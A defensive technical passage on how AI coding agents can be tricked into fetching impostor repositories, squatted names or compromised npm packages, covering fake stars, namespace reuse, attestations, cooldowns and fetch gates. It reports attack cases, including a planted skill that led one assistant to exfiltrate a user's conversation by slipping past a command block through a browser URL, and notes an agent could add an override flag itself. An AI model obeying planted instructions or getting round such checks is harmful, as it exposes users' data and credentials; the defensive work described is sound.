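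Nobody knows how common this is. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code* (2025) summarises a study that looked for impersonation in 12.5 million GitHub commits. The researchers found it hard to detect because GitHub treats it the same as ordinary collaboration. When a maintainer (someone who looks after a project) accepts another person's changes, the maintainer's account often adds commits in that person's name, so a mismatch between account and name doesn't prove impersonation. Developers can sign their commits cryptographically, but the study found that few do, partly because it is inconvenient. A gate that accepted only signed commits would therefore cause many false blocks.

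GitHub compiles the contributor list from the commits, so it has the same weakness. Issues (bug reports and questions) and comments are somewhat better evidence because each comes from a logged-in account, but an attacker with several accounts can still fake a conversation. If the main reason to trust a project is its well-known author, the agent can check whether that person's own website or account links to the repository.

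### Purchased stars and scripted downloads

Hao He and colleagues built a tool to find suspected fake stars in GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same repositories within 30 days of one another. It found 6.0 million such stars.

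Popular projects also receive some fake stars, perhaps because the sellers want their accounts to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories with a sudden burst of fake stars that made up a substantial share of their stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the worst month, these repositories made up 16.7% of those that gained at least 50 stars.

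An outsider can't prove that a particular star is fake, so the researchers tested the tool indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. GitHub had deleted 90% of the repositories the tool flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Many of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Only 229 of the flagged repositories had links to packages in registries, so fake stars were much less common among packages that agents install by name.

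In July 2024, seven sellers charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star. At the lower prices, the 63 stars on the fake skill collection that Island found would have cost about $8. Matching the genuine collection's 67,000 stars would have cost at least $6,700, if a seller could supply that many. Requiring 50 stars adds about $6 to the cost of an attack. Stars are therefore more useful for comparing two repositories that claim to be the same project than as a minimum requirement.

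Purchased stars don't seem to persuade many people. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran an experiment on 622 new Python packages. They chose 100 at random, asked people they knew to star the packages' repositories, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of those repositories. By the end, the median repository with only volunteers' stars had 19 more stars than the untreated ones, and the median repository with purchased stars as well had 69 more. Three months later, they found no effect on downloads.

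In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to 100. This didn't lead to more downloads by other people either. Shen and Sood note that both interventions were small and that their experiments couldn't have detected a few extra victims.

These results are only mildly reassuring about agents. A person may ignore a star count or look for other evidence, but a program that requires 50 stars will always accept fake ones. Neither study tested how agents respond to inflated numbers.

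A program can also examine the accounts that gave the stars. All the stars that Shen and Sood bought came from accounts created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase. Comparing the creation dates of a sample of these accounts would have exposed this. This check would miss more careful sellers, since the accounts that He and colleagues caught acting in groups had been active for about as long as those of ordinary users.

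### When a name changes hands

A new owner can take over a name with an excellent record that they did nothing to earn. Saraf and Balassiano investigated this on Hugging Face for Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). When an organization deletes its account, its name becomes available again. A stranger can then register it, create a model with the same name as the old one, and receive requests from every program that still uses the old address.

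If nobody has taken the name, those programs get an error, so their users know that something is wrong. A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old addresses to the new ones, so the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and recreates the models, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's files, with no interruption and no change to their own code.

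Saraf and Balassiano tested the risk on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with a hidden backdoor. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. Vertex AI had marked its abandoned models as verified, but that verification didn't cover who would own the account name later.

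Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. But they also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names available for registration, sometimes in default settings and example code. Someone auditing an agent should therefore search its instructions, its configuration files and the code it runs for old addresses.

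GitHub also lets others claim the names of renamed and deleted accounts, though it permanently retires the addresses of repositories that people were cloning heavily at the time. The numeric IDs in its API are a safer way to recognise an owner. Accounts and repositories keep their IDs after a rename, and a stranger who takes over the name gets a different one.

Suppose an organization approves dkessler/harborlight and records both IDs. If dkessler renames the account, the address changes but the IDs still match, so the fetch gate can accept the new address. If dkessler deletes the account and a stranger registers the name, the gate should refuse because the IDs are different, even though the address is the same. A gate that had recorded only the name would reject the renamed account and accept the stranger's. If dkessler transfers the repository to another developer, only the owner's ID changes,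 and a person should look at the new owner before the gate accepts the repository.

Genuine projects sometimes change their names. One of the ten recent repositories in the cloning experiments did so during the study, and Spira and colleagues had to count the new name as correct. The npm flaw tied publishing rights to a repository's name, where an ID would also have been safer.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit of a model or repository when the latest version isn't needed. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so a new owner can't reuse the old identifier for different files. For sensitive uses, they advise keeping a checked copy in storage the organization controls. Neither method brings in later security fixes automatically.

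### How age limits treat new projects

Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, advises designers of coding agents to reject packages below a minimum age or popularity. The ten recent projects that Spira and colleagues tested show how an age limit would affect genuine repositories. The table gives each project's age on 15 April 2026 and its share of wrong addresses, averaged across the six models that answered from memory.

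| Project | Created | Age in days | Wrong addresses | 30-day limit | 180-day limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ui-tars-desktop | 19 January 2025 | 451 | 67% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Archon | 7 February 2025 | 432 | 83% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| pageindex | 1 April 2025 | 379 | 100% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| vibe-kanban | 14 June 2025 | 305 | 100% | Pass | Pass | Block |
| Kronos | 1 July 2025 | 288 | 100% | Pass | Pass | Block |
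| VoxCPM | 16 September 2025 | 211 | 74% | Pass | Pass | Block |
| antigravity-manager | 26 November 2025 | 140 | 100% | Pass | Block | Block |
| oh-my-opencode | 3 December 2025 | 133 | 100% | Pass | Block | Block |
| claudian | 5 December 2025 | 131 | 100% | Pass | Block | Block |
| DeepTutor | 28 December 2025 | 108 | 100% | Pass | Block | Block |

(Spira and colleagues' paper misprints the month for VoxCPM as 19. September fits its place in their list.)

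The 180-day limit blocks four genuine projects, and no model ever named the right owner for any of them. The one-year limit blocks seven, including six of the seven projects whose owners every model always got wrong. An age limit is therefore most likely to reject the projects that most need a check.

All ten pass the 30-day limit, but only because the youngest was more than three months old in April. DeepTutor was 13 days old on 10 January and would have failed then.

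A fixed minimum age also doesn't keep fakes out for long. If a stranger had copied DeepTutor on 1 January, four days after the original was created, the copy would have passed any age limit only four days after the genuine project did.

Comparing the two creation dates would work better, because a copy is usually younger than the original. An attacker can get around this by renaming an old repository and replacing its files, since the creation date doesn't change. The older of two repositories may also be an unrelated project with the same name. Age is more useful for deciding when to ask for more evidence. A gate could accept a two-week-old repository if the developer's established website links to it, and otherwise check with the user.

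### The axios compromise

All of these checks can be accurate and still miss malware. Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, has a long, legitimate history and more than 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of it.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of how this happened. About two weeks earlier, the attacker had posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the update, which was malware that gave the attacker access to the npm account.

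The attacker left axios's own code unchanged and added a dependency, another package that npm installs along with axios. Koi's *Axios Compromised* reports that the first version of that package was a clean copy of a legitimate library, published only to give the package a history, because scanners are more suspicious of a package with no earlier versions. The malicious version followed about 18 hours later.

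The new axios release appeared at 00:21 UTC. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds later and eventually confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. Outsiders noticed the attack around 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker deleted them using the maintainer's account. Another member of the project then contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

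An agent installing axios during those three hours would have found the right name, the right publisher and real download figures. The lack of warnings on the project's page would also have misled it, because the attacker could edit that page.

### Waiting before installing a new version

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes software ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time. A cooldown longer than three hours would have prevented installation of the malicious axios releases. It also has to cover dependencies and measure the age of each version rather than of the package, because the attacker had published a harmless first version of the dependency used in the attack the day before.

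The main evidence for waiting is that people discover many attacks quickly. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks on software packages and found that eight had lasted less than a week. In another attack on the Nx build tools in August 2025, the malicious versions were available for four to five hours. Schneider writes in *Dependency cooldowns* that thousands of developers had passwords, keys or other secrets stolen in that time.

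Ten attacks are a small sample, and it excludes attacks that nobody has discovered. Some attacks also stay undetected for longer. In 2024, the backdoored releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool, were public for about five weeks before anyone noticed the backdoor, which came from an attacker who had spent a long time earning the maintainer's trust. A fake package that few people install may also go unnoticed for months, so waiting helps more with hijacked popular packages than with squatted names.

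Early users of waiting periods most often choose seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. GitHub added waiting periods to Dependabot in July 2025, and 135 of the repositories had tried them by the end of April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64% used seven days. This may partly reflect a default, because many projects added the setting in response to warnings from security-checking tools, and one such tool, zizmor, checks for seven days. Dependabot now waits three days by default.

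Nesbitt suggests that agents wait 24 to 72 hours. That would have been long enough in the axios and Nx cases, and it would delay legitimate updates less than a one-week wait would.

Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. A seven-day wait leaves a project vulnerable for another week, while attackers can study the published fix to learn how to exploit the old version. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has a published security warning. These exemptions should depend on an independent database of known flaws, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A genuine fix that isn't in the database yet will still have to wait.

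Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install new versions first and suffer the consequences. This is partly true, since both axios and Nx had victims before anyone raised the alarm. But security companies also scan new releases automatically and can find malware without waiting for a victim. If everyone waited a week, discovery would depend mostly on those scanners and on researchers, and nobody has measured how much longer it would take.

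A waiting period also has to apply to the command the agent runs. Dependabot's delay covers only the updates Dependabot proposes, so an agent that runs npm install needs npm's own setting. npm, pip and most other popular package managers for JavaScript and Python now have one, but Nesbitt found that Go and several others still don't. For those, the fetch gate would have to check the release date itself.

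The gate also needs a date that the publisher can't choose. For GitHub Actions (reusable steps for building and testing software), Dependabot counts from the commit date rather than the release date. Nesbitt points out that code committed 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait. Since Git accepts any date the committer supplies, an attacker could also make a new commit look 100 days old. It is safer to count from when the registry received the file.

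## What signed build records add

An attestation is a signed record of which source and build process produced a published file. It is better evidence than the repository link on a package's page, because an uploader can link to any repository but normally can't produce an attestation for someone else's.

### How a package gets its record

The simplest way to get an attestation on npm is trusted publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. Before that, developers who automated their releases usually stored an npm token, a kind of long-lived password, with their build service, and anyone who stole it could publish. Suppose dkessler publishes harborlight on npm as harborlight-app. With trusted publishing, dkessler tells npm which repository may publish the package and which workflow file contains the release steps. A release then works like this:

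1. dkessler starts the release workflow, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, runs it on a temporary machine.
2. GitHub gives that run a signed identity token. The token lists the repository, the workflow, the commit and the branch (a separate line of development within a repository).
3. npm compares the token with dkessler's settings and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
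4. Sigstore, a public signing service, confirms that the token came from GitHub. The build can then sign a statement containing the same details and a fingerprint of the package file. Sigstore adds an entry to a permanent public log.
5. A user's installer checks the signature and the fingerprint, then compares the repository and the other details with what it expected.

The first four steps run automatically once dkessler starts the release, but the comparison in step 5 does not, because npm has no record of which repository the user had in mind.

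SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for these records and for the build services that make them. At its Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't interfere with another or access the signing keys. According to the SLSA project, npm's built-in attestations meet Level 2.

### What a valid record proves

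A valid record shows that a file came from a build in a particular repository at a particular commit. The repository may still be the wrong one, and the code may still be malicious.

As with PyPI's verified links, a squatter can get a valid record by publishing from a copy of the project. If a stranger publishes a package from harborlight/harborlight, its record accurately names that repository:

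| Check | dkessler's package | Stranger's package |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a valid record? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the record match dkessler/harborlight? | Yes | No |
| Does the record match harborlight/harborlight? | No | Yes |

An agent could easily make the comparison in the last row, because harborlight/harborlight is the address it tends to guess. It would then accept the stranger's package, which has a genuine signature, and reject the real one. The agent has to get the expected repository from a trust anchor, such as dkessler's own website.

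Once the agent has identified the right repository, it can use a signed build record to detect an impostor package. The stranger who registered clerk-next-fix-auth-protection could not have produced a record of a build in Clerk's repository without breaking into it.

Attestations cover published files. When an agent clones a repository or copies a skill from one, there is usually no build and so no record to check.

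### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. The malicious versions had valid attestations (signed build records).

According to the SLSA project and TanStack's security advisory, which GitLab reproduces in its vulnerability database, the attacker copied TanStack's repository and used the copy to propose a change, as anyone can. Build services normally run proposed code with few permissions, but one of TanStack's workflows ran the attacker's code with the project's own access.

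The attacker's code then added malicious files to a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. When the genuine release workflow next ran, it loaded these files, which read the run's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker copied the method for reading the token unchanged from an incident in March 2025.

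The attestations listed the right repository, the right workflow and the main branch, because the builds had run there. A checker who knew all three would have approved the malicious versions. The malware later infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

Several reports described the attestations as Level 3. The SLSA project replies that the build service didn't meet Level 3, which forbids letting one build plant files in a cache that another build uses. It argues that meeting this requirement would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the requirement is specific and the attack depended on breaking it.

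GitHub lets developers reach Level 3 by calling a shared release workflow instead of writing their own. Fewer people can then tamper with a build, but everyone depends on whoever controls the shared workflow.

Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because a test in the workflow had caught a problem. This sign of trouble was outside the attestations, and the standard tools for checking attestations don't look at whether a run succeeded. A fetch gate could look up a run's result on GitHub and refuse versions from failed runs, though an attacker could get around this by letting the run finish normally.

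An independent rebuild would be harder to defeat. Someone else builds the package from the same source on their own machines and compares the result with the published file. A rebuild of TanStack's packages wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so its files would have differed from the published ones. The comparison works only for projects whose builds produce identical files every time, and it can't detect malicious code already in the source.

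Similar attacks followed. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a tool called OpenAPI React Query Codegen. All ten had valid attestations, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes another package, compromised in September, that also had a valid attestation.

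### The Red Hat compromise

On 1 June, an attacker published malicious versions of packages in @redhat-cloud-services, an official npm scope of the software company Red Hat. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 32 packages were affected. This time the attestations contained enough information to expose the attack.

BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) traces the releases to a maintainer's GitHub account, which the attacker had probably entered with stolen credentials. The account couldn't change the main branch without a review, but it could create new branches. The attacker created randomly named branches, each with a workflow file that had the same filename as the genuine release workflow. These workflows published the malware. BoostSecurity Labs recovered nine branches from later in the day, each of which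 had existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

npm accepted the releases because trusted publishing, by default, checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch or the contents of the file. PyPI uses the same model. The attestation for one malicious version correctly gives its branch as oidc-61fff775, and it remains in Sigstore's public log even though npm has removed the package. A checker that accepted only releases from the main branch would have refused it.

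Some genuine projects release from version tags (labels for particular commits) or from a branch for an older version. A gate could therefore compare a new release with the branches and tags in the package's earlier records, and flag anything unusual for a person to review.

Developers can also close the gap by setting npm to require a GitHub environment, which is a named set of rules for a release. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026) explains that they must also limit the environment to the main branch on GitHub. Otherwise an attacker's workflow can use the environment from another branch. BoostSecurity Labs infers, but has not confirmed, that Red Hat hadn't required an environment, because npm accepted releases from arbitrary branches. The setting also fails if the stolen account can change the repository's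 rules.

Later that day, the attacker also targeted developers without going through npm, by using the account to add files to existing branches in Red Hat's repositories. The files would run a malicious script when someone opened the project in the VS Code editor or started a Claude Code session in it. An agent that cloned one of those branches would have been using the right repository from the right owner, but would have had no attestation to check.

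### SlugFest

In June 2026, the security company Bloom Security reported a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that it later named SlugFest. When a developer authorized a repository, npm stored the repository's name and ignored its permanent numeric ID, although GitHub's tokens contained both.

Suppose dkessler authorized dkessler/harborlight to publish harborlight-app, but renamed the GitHub account before making a release this way. A stranger could have registered the old account name, created a repository called harborlight and added a workflow with the right filename. npm would then have let the stranger publish new versions of dkessler's package. The attestation would have been valid and would have listed the repository as dkessler/harborlight.

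Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were minor. Bloom carried out the full attack on a package of its own but doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw against other people's packages.

Only some renamed repositories left packages open to hijacking. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the ID only until the repository had published the package once, so the exposed packages were those whose developers had set up trusted publishing but never completed a release from the authorized repository. Bloom also left out the heavily cloned repositories whose names GitHub retires.

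GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new authorization now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes successfully, and the first release ties the authorization to the permanent ID. GitHub told Zorz that the change "limits the risk of trusting a repository or project name that changes ownership." Some risk remains because a name could still change hands within the 48 hours.

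A registry could avoid this window by storing the ID from the start. Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks, already does this for its own deployments. Customers can specify the numeric IDs of the owner and repository, and a branch or tag (Arderne, 2026, *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions*).

Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. The estimate comes from monitoring dozens of organizations, which may not be representative. Adebayo (2026) adds in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though this doesn't mean that anyone had taken the package over.

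### What a gate should compare

A gate that requires only a valid attestation would have accepted every malicious package described above. The table shows the effect of adding requirements, with each row including those above it. In the last column, a stranger has taken over a repository name that the gate had approved.

| The gate requires | Stranger's copy of harborlight | TanStack | Red Hat | Name taken over |
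|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid attestation | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The expected repository name | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A usual release branch or tag | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| The repository's stored ID | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

An organization that already stores the IDs of approved repositories can check them against npm's attestations, which include the repository's ID for builds on GitHub. None of the requirements stops the TanStack packages, so a gate also needs protection that doesn't depend on the attestation, such as a waiting period for new versions.

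The expected workflow can change for innocent reasons. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* explains that a package can now have several authorized workflows, such as one for stable versions and another for test versions. A release has to match only one of them, so a developer who adds a strict authorization gains no protection until they remove the looser one.

SLSA version 1.2 adds records of how the source code changed, including who made a change and whether the project's review rules applied. A gate that also required these records could refuse unreviewed code, even if it came from the right repository. Checking so many records for every dependency takes a lot of work, so SLSA also lets a trusted organization check them and publish a single signed summary.

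### When there is no record

A missing attestation often has a harmless explanation. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) notes that npm can't provide one for a package built from a private repository. A package that a developer publishes from their own computer won't have one either. Refusing every package without an attestation would therefore block some legitimate ones.

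A missing attestation is more suspicious if earlier versions had one, because someone may have published the latest version with a stolen token. The gate should hold that version until a person finds out why the attestation is missing. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* describes a campaign that spread to other developers' packages mostly through stolen tokens and without attestations. Endor Labs counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages. A gate that compared versions would have caught any that lacked attestations when their predecessors had them.

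If a package has never had an attestation, the gate has to rely on the official link and the owner's history, or ask the user. But it should immediately refuse a package with an invalid attestation, because a bad signature or a fingerprint that doesn't match the file means something has gone wrong.

More npm packages may soon have attestations. Starting in January 2027, npm plans to block direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, which gives developers a reason to switch to trusted publishing. For those who can't switch, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that submit a version for a maintainer to approve. BoostSecurity Labs believes an approval step would have stopped the Red Hat releases. But npm shows the approval history only to a package's maintainers, so a gate run by someone else can't require approval.

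## Making the checks compulsory and testing them

A provenance check protects the user only if it runs every time. Cursor CLI did not use its search tool in about a third of its runs, and an agent can skip a check of the official link just as easily. How reliably a check runs depends on where in the system the developer puts it.

### Where a rule can sit

| Place | Can the model skip it? | Main gap |
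|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Yes | Covers only the dangers it names |
| Worked examples for the planner | Yes | Makes a check more likely, not certain |
| Inspection of the plan | No, but it can act outside the plan | Doesn't see downloads inside scripts |
| Fetch gate | Only by a route the gate doesn't watch | Has to recognise every kind of download |
| Company proxy or approved list | No, if the network blocks all other routes | Someone has to review each new project |
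| Human approval | No, if the harness enforces it | People approve out of habit |

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf measured how far instructions help. They gave three OpenAI models a project whose list of required packages contained a line pointing to an attacker's registry. With no security advice, the models never caught it. With three increasingly specific prompts about package sources, they caught it in 33%, 87% and 93% of runs (15 runs per prompt). A second project required a library version with a known security flaw, and the models installed it every time, whatever the prompt. None of the prompts had mentioned versions. With a different instruction, to check versions against known flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

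The models could often recognize a bad package, but did so only after installing it. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the problem every time. In 1,080 runs with misspelled or confusing package names, agents installed the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those cases they warned the user afterwards, when an attacker's code could already have run.

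Spira and colleagues propose three changes to the agent's own software but tested none of them. The first is to give the planner, the part of an agent that breaks a request into steps, worked examples in which a search comes before a clone. The model can still produce a plan that leaves out the search.

The second is to have ordinary software look for words such as "clone" or "install" in the request and for download steps in the plan. This software always runs, but it can miss downloads, because a request like "get this project working" contains no such words and a plan to run a setup script doesn't list what the script will download.

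The third is to change the download tool so that it won't run until the agent has searched. The agent can't skip the search when it uses that tool, but if it has a shell, it can call Git directly. Any search also satisfies the rule, even one that returned a squatter's page, so the tool should require evidence that the address is correct.

### Gates and proxies

Bagmar and Saraf also built a fetch gate for Claude Code, about 400 lines long. It intercepts the command that installs Python packages and applies seven checks, including the package's age, its source and its similarity to other names. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they designed it for. To test for false blocks, they ran its name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. The checks flagged five, including tomli, which is one letter away from toml.

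The gate missed one attack, an error message that told the agent to install a real but unrelated package. The package itself showed no signs of a problem, so the gate allowed it, but every model refused because the instruction came from an unusual source. The gate did block library versions with known flaws, which no model refused in 270 runs without security instructions. Using a gate with a cautious model therefore works better than using either alone.

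The score of 10 out of 11 probably overstates how well the gate works, since Bagmar and Saraf tested it only on attacks they had built it to stop. The gate also checks only the text of the install command, so it doesn't cover commands such as uv sync, which name no package and install whatever the project's files list.

A company package proxy avoids that problem. This server fetches packages from the public registries for everyone in the organization. If the network blocks direct access to the registries, every installation has to go through the proxy, whichever command the agent used. The proxy can then apply an approved list or the checks from earlier sections. Repositories, skills and model files need a similar route, because a clone from GitHub doesn't pass through a proxy for npm packages.

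In the AI agent OpenClaw, an administrator can set an install policy that returns allow, warn or block. After a warning, a person at the terminal sees the reasons and has to type the skill's name to continue. If nobody is there, the installation stops unless the command includes a flag acknowledging the warning. No flag overrides a block or a failure of the policy itself, so a crash doesn't let the download through. An agent that can run shell commands might add the acknowledgement flag itself, so whoever sets up the policy should prevent it from doing so.

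### A decision procedure

A gate needs three answers: allow, ask and refuse. With only two, it would have to either trust or reject every project that has no official website. The harness passes it the user's request and the exact address in the agent's command, and the gate works through these steps:

1. Look up the address. If the registry has no such resource, or the lookup fails, refuse.
2. Compare the resource with existing records. Refuse if a malware database lists it, if its signature is invalid, or if its permanent ID differs from the one the organization approved.
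3. Find the official link, starting from the approved list or a website the user supplied. If it leads to this address, continue. If it leads elsewhere, refuse and give the agent the official address. If there is no starting point, or several genuine projects fit the request, ask the user.
4. Examine the version. If it is still in its waiting period, or lacks a signed build record that earlier versions had, hold it and ask a person to review it.
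5. Allow the download of that exact version or commit, and record the decision.

This is how the procedure handles harborlight:

| What the agent tries to fetch | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| harborlight/harborlight, account unregistered | No such repository | Refuse |
| harborlight/harborlight, a stranger's copy | dkessler's website links to a different address | Refuse and return dkessler/harborlight |
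| dkessler/harborlight, website supplied by the user | The website links to it | Allow |
| dkessler/harborlight, no known website | No starting point | Ask |
| Either of two genuine projects called harborlight | Both have official links | Ask which one |
| dkessler/harborlight, after a stranger re-registers the account name | The repository's ID has changed | Refuse |
| harborlight-app, a version released an hour ago | Still in its waiting period | Ask |
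| dkessler/harborlight, after a thief takes over the account | The link and ID still match | Allow, wrongly |

The refusal in the second row barely inconveniences the user, because the agent can retry at once with the right address. The last row shows why the gate can't be the only defence.

The starting point in step 3 must not come from the model, which might suggest a website that the squatter had built.

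The gate should also ignore claims in a resource's description about that resource or its rivals. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested how easily such claims sway an agent, using 72 pairs of catalogue entries for packages that could do the same job. One entry in each pair contained a single sentence about the other package, such as whether anyone still maintained it. That sentence misled the agent in all 72 pairs. When the claim carried a valid signature, the agent was still misled in 69 pairs, and in half its replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

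### How often people would have to decide

Bloom Security's estimate of about 70 agent installations a month on a typical machine and up to 350 on a developer's is the best available, but it comes from a vendor with an interest in the problem. The number of approval requests depends on how many of these installations the gate flags:

| Share of installations flagged | Typical machine, requests a month | Developer's machine, requests a month |
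|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 350 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.35 | 1.75 |

The 5% is an assumption. Bagmar and Saraf's gate flagged 0.5% of very popular packages, and obscure ones would probably trigger more questions. At 5%, a developer would see slightly less than one request per working day, which seems manageable, but a company with 200 developers would have 3,500 requests a month. At two minutes each, those would take about 117 hours.

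The details Adebayo reports roughly support these totals. Bloom found three agents on an average machine, each installing 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day, which makes 27 to 108 in 30 days. On developers' machines, it found five or more agents and two to three installations a day. That fits 350 a month only if each agent makes two to three installations a day, since five agents would then install 300 to 450.

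The real burden could be higher or lower. Bloom didn't count indirect dependencies, which a thorough gate would also check. But agents probably install many of the same packages repeatedly, and a gate that stores approvals would need only one for each package.

Users asked to approve a download may not decide well. Spira and colleagues consider it increasingly impractical to rely on human approval, because agents are already widely used and are quickly becoming more autonomous. Yuan and colleagues add that many agents approve installations automatically, that users tend to accept what their own agent recommends, and that the request often shows only a name. These objections are strongest when users must approve every installation. Users are likely to pay more attention if requests are rare. Because they can't judge a request that says only "Install harborlight?", each one should show the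 full address, the owner, any other projects with that name and the check that failed.

### Code that arrives later

A gate that examines only the resource named in the command misses most of what an installation downloads. According to research that Bagmar and Saraf cite, installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The attacker in the axios case used this route. A gate should therefore have the package manager list every package it would install, then check each one before permitting the installation. If a lockfile (a saved list of exact versions) exists, the agent should install from it without changing it.

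Even that list doesn't include code that a project downloads when it runs. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN security programme used Claude Code to show that a clean-looking GitHub repository can expose an agent to hidden instructions and put the user's credentials at risk.

Even with good provenance checks, the agent needs limited permissions. It can install packages in a sandbox that contains no passwords or access keys, with installation scripts switched off unless someone has approved them. The sandbox can cut off network access once the files have downloaded. If a task requires a credential, a short-lived one that works only for that task limits what a thief can do with it.

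Partial restrictions are easier to get around. ZeroClaw, one of the OpenClaw-compatible assistants that Spira and colleagues tested, blocks a common command for sending data over the internet. When a planted skill contained instructions to send out the user's conversation, the assistant got around the block by opening the browser at a web address that contained the conversation. NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, and its developers replied that the attack had stayed inside the container, as intended. The container protects the rest of the computer, but not the conversation or anything else the agent can read.

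### What platforms could change

Users and companies can set up gates, but the registries decide who may register a name. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub make repository names unique across the site. GitHub could remove owners from addresses, or keep them but refuse any repository name already used by another account. Nobody could then create harborlight/harborlight while dkessler/harborlight existed, and the researchers couldn't have made the copy they used in their experiment.

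However, many legitimate repositories share a name. Developers who want to contribute to a project usually fork it, and the fork keeps the project's name by default. Developers of unrelated projects also choose the same ordinary words as names. A uniqueness rule would give each name to whoever claimed it first, so a stranger who heard about harborlight before its release could claim the name and stop dkessler from using it. The rule also wouldn't help with names that nobody has used yet. Package names on PyPI are already unique, and squatters can still register names that models invent.

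The researchers also suggest that platforms register likely wrong names themselves and redirect them to the genuine project. This looks feasible for popular new repositories. For each of the ten recent projects in their study, the ten most common answers included at least one unregistered address, often just the project's name doubled. GitHub would still have to decide which of two harborlight projects should get the redirect.

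Reserving names would cover less of the problem for skills. Yuan and colleagues found 410 invented names that came from at least two of the tested configurations, but these made up only 15.3% of invented recommendations. This share is approximate because some of the study's counts don't fit together. Yuan and colleagues therefore see reservation as an addition to exact lookups, not a replacement.

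ClawHub already has a procedure that could support redirects. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* says that staff can reserve a disputed name, transfer it or redirect it to another name. They accept evidence such as a project's official documentation, its GitHub history or control of a web domain. But someone has to notice the problem and file a claim, which may happen only after people have installed the wrong skill. Redirects also help when a developer renames a skill, since OpenClaw's *http api* says that the old slug still leads to it.

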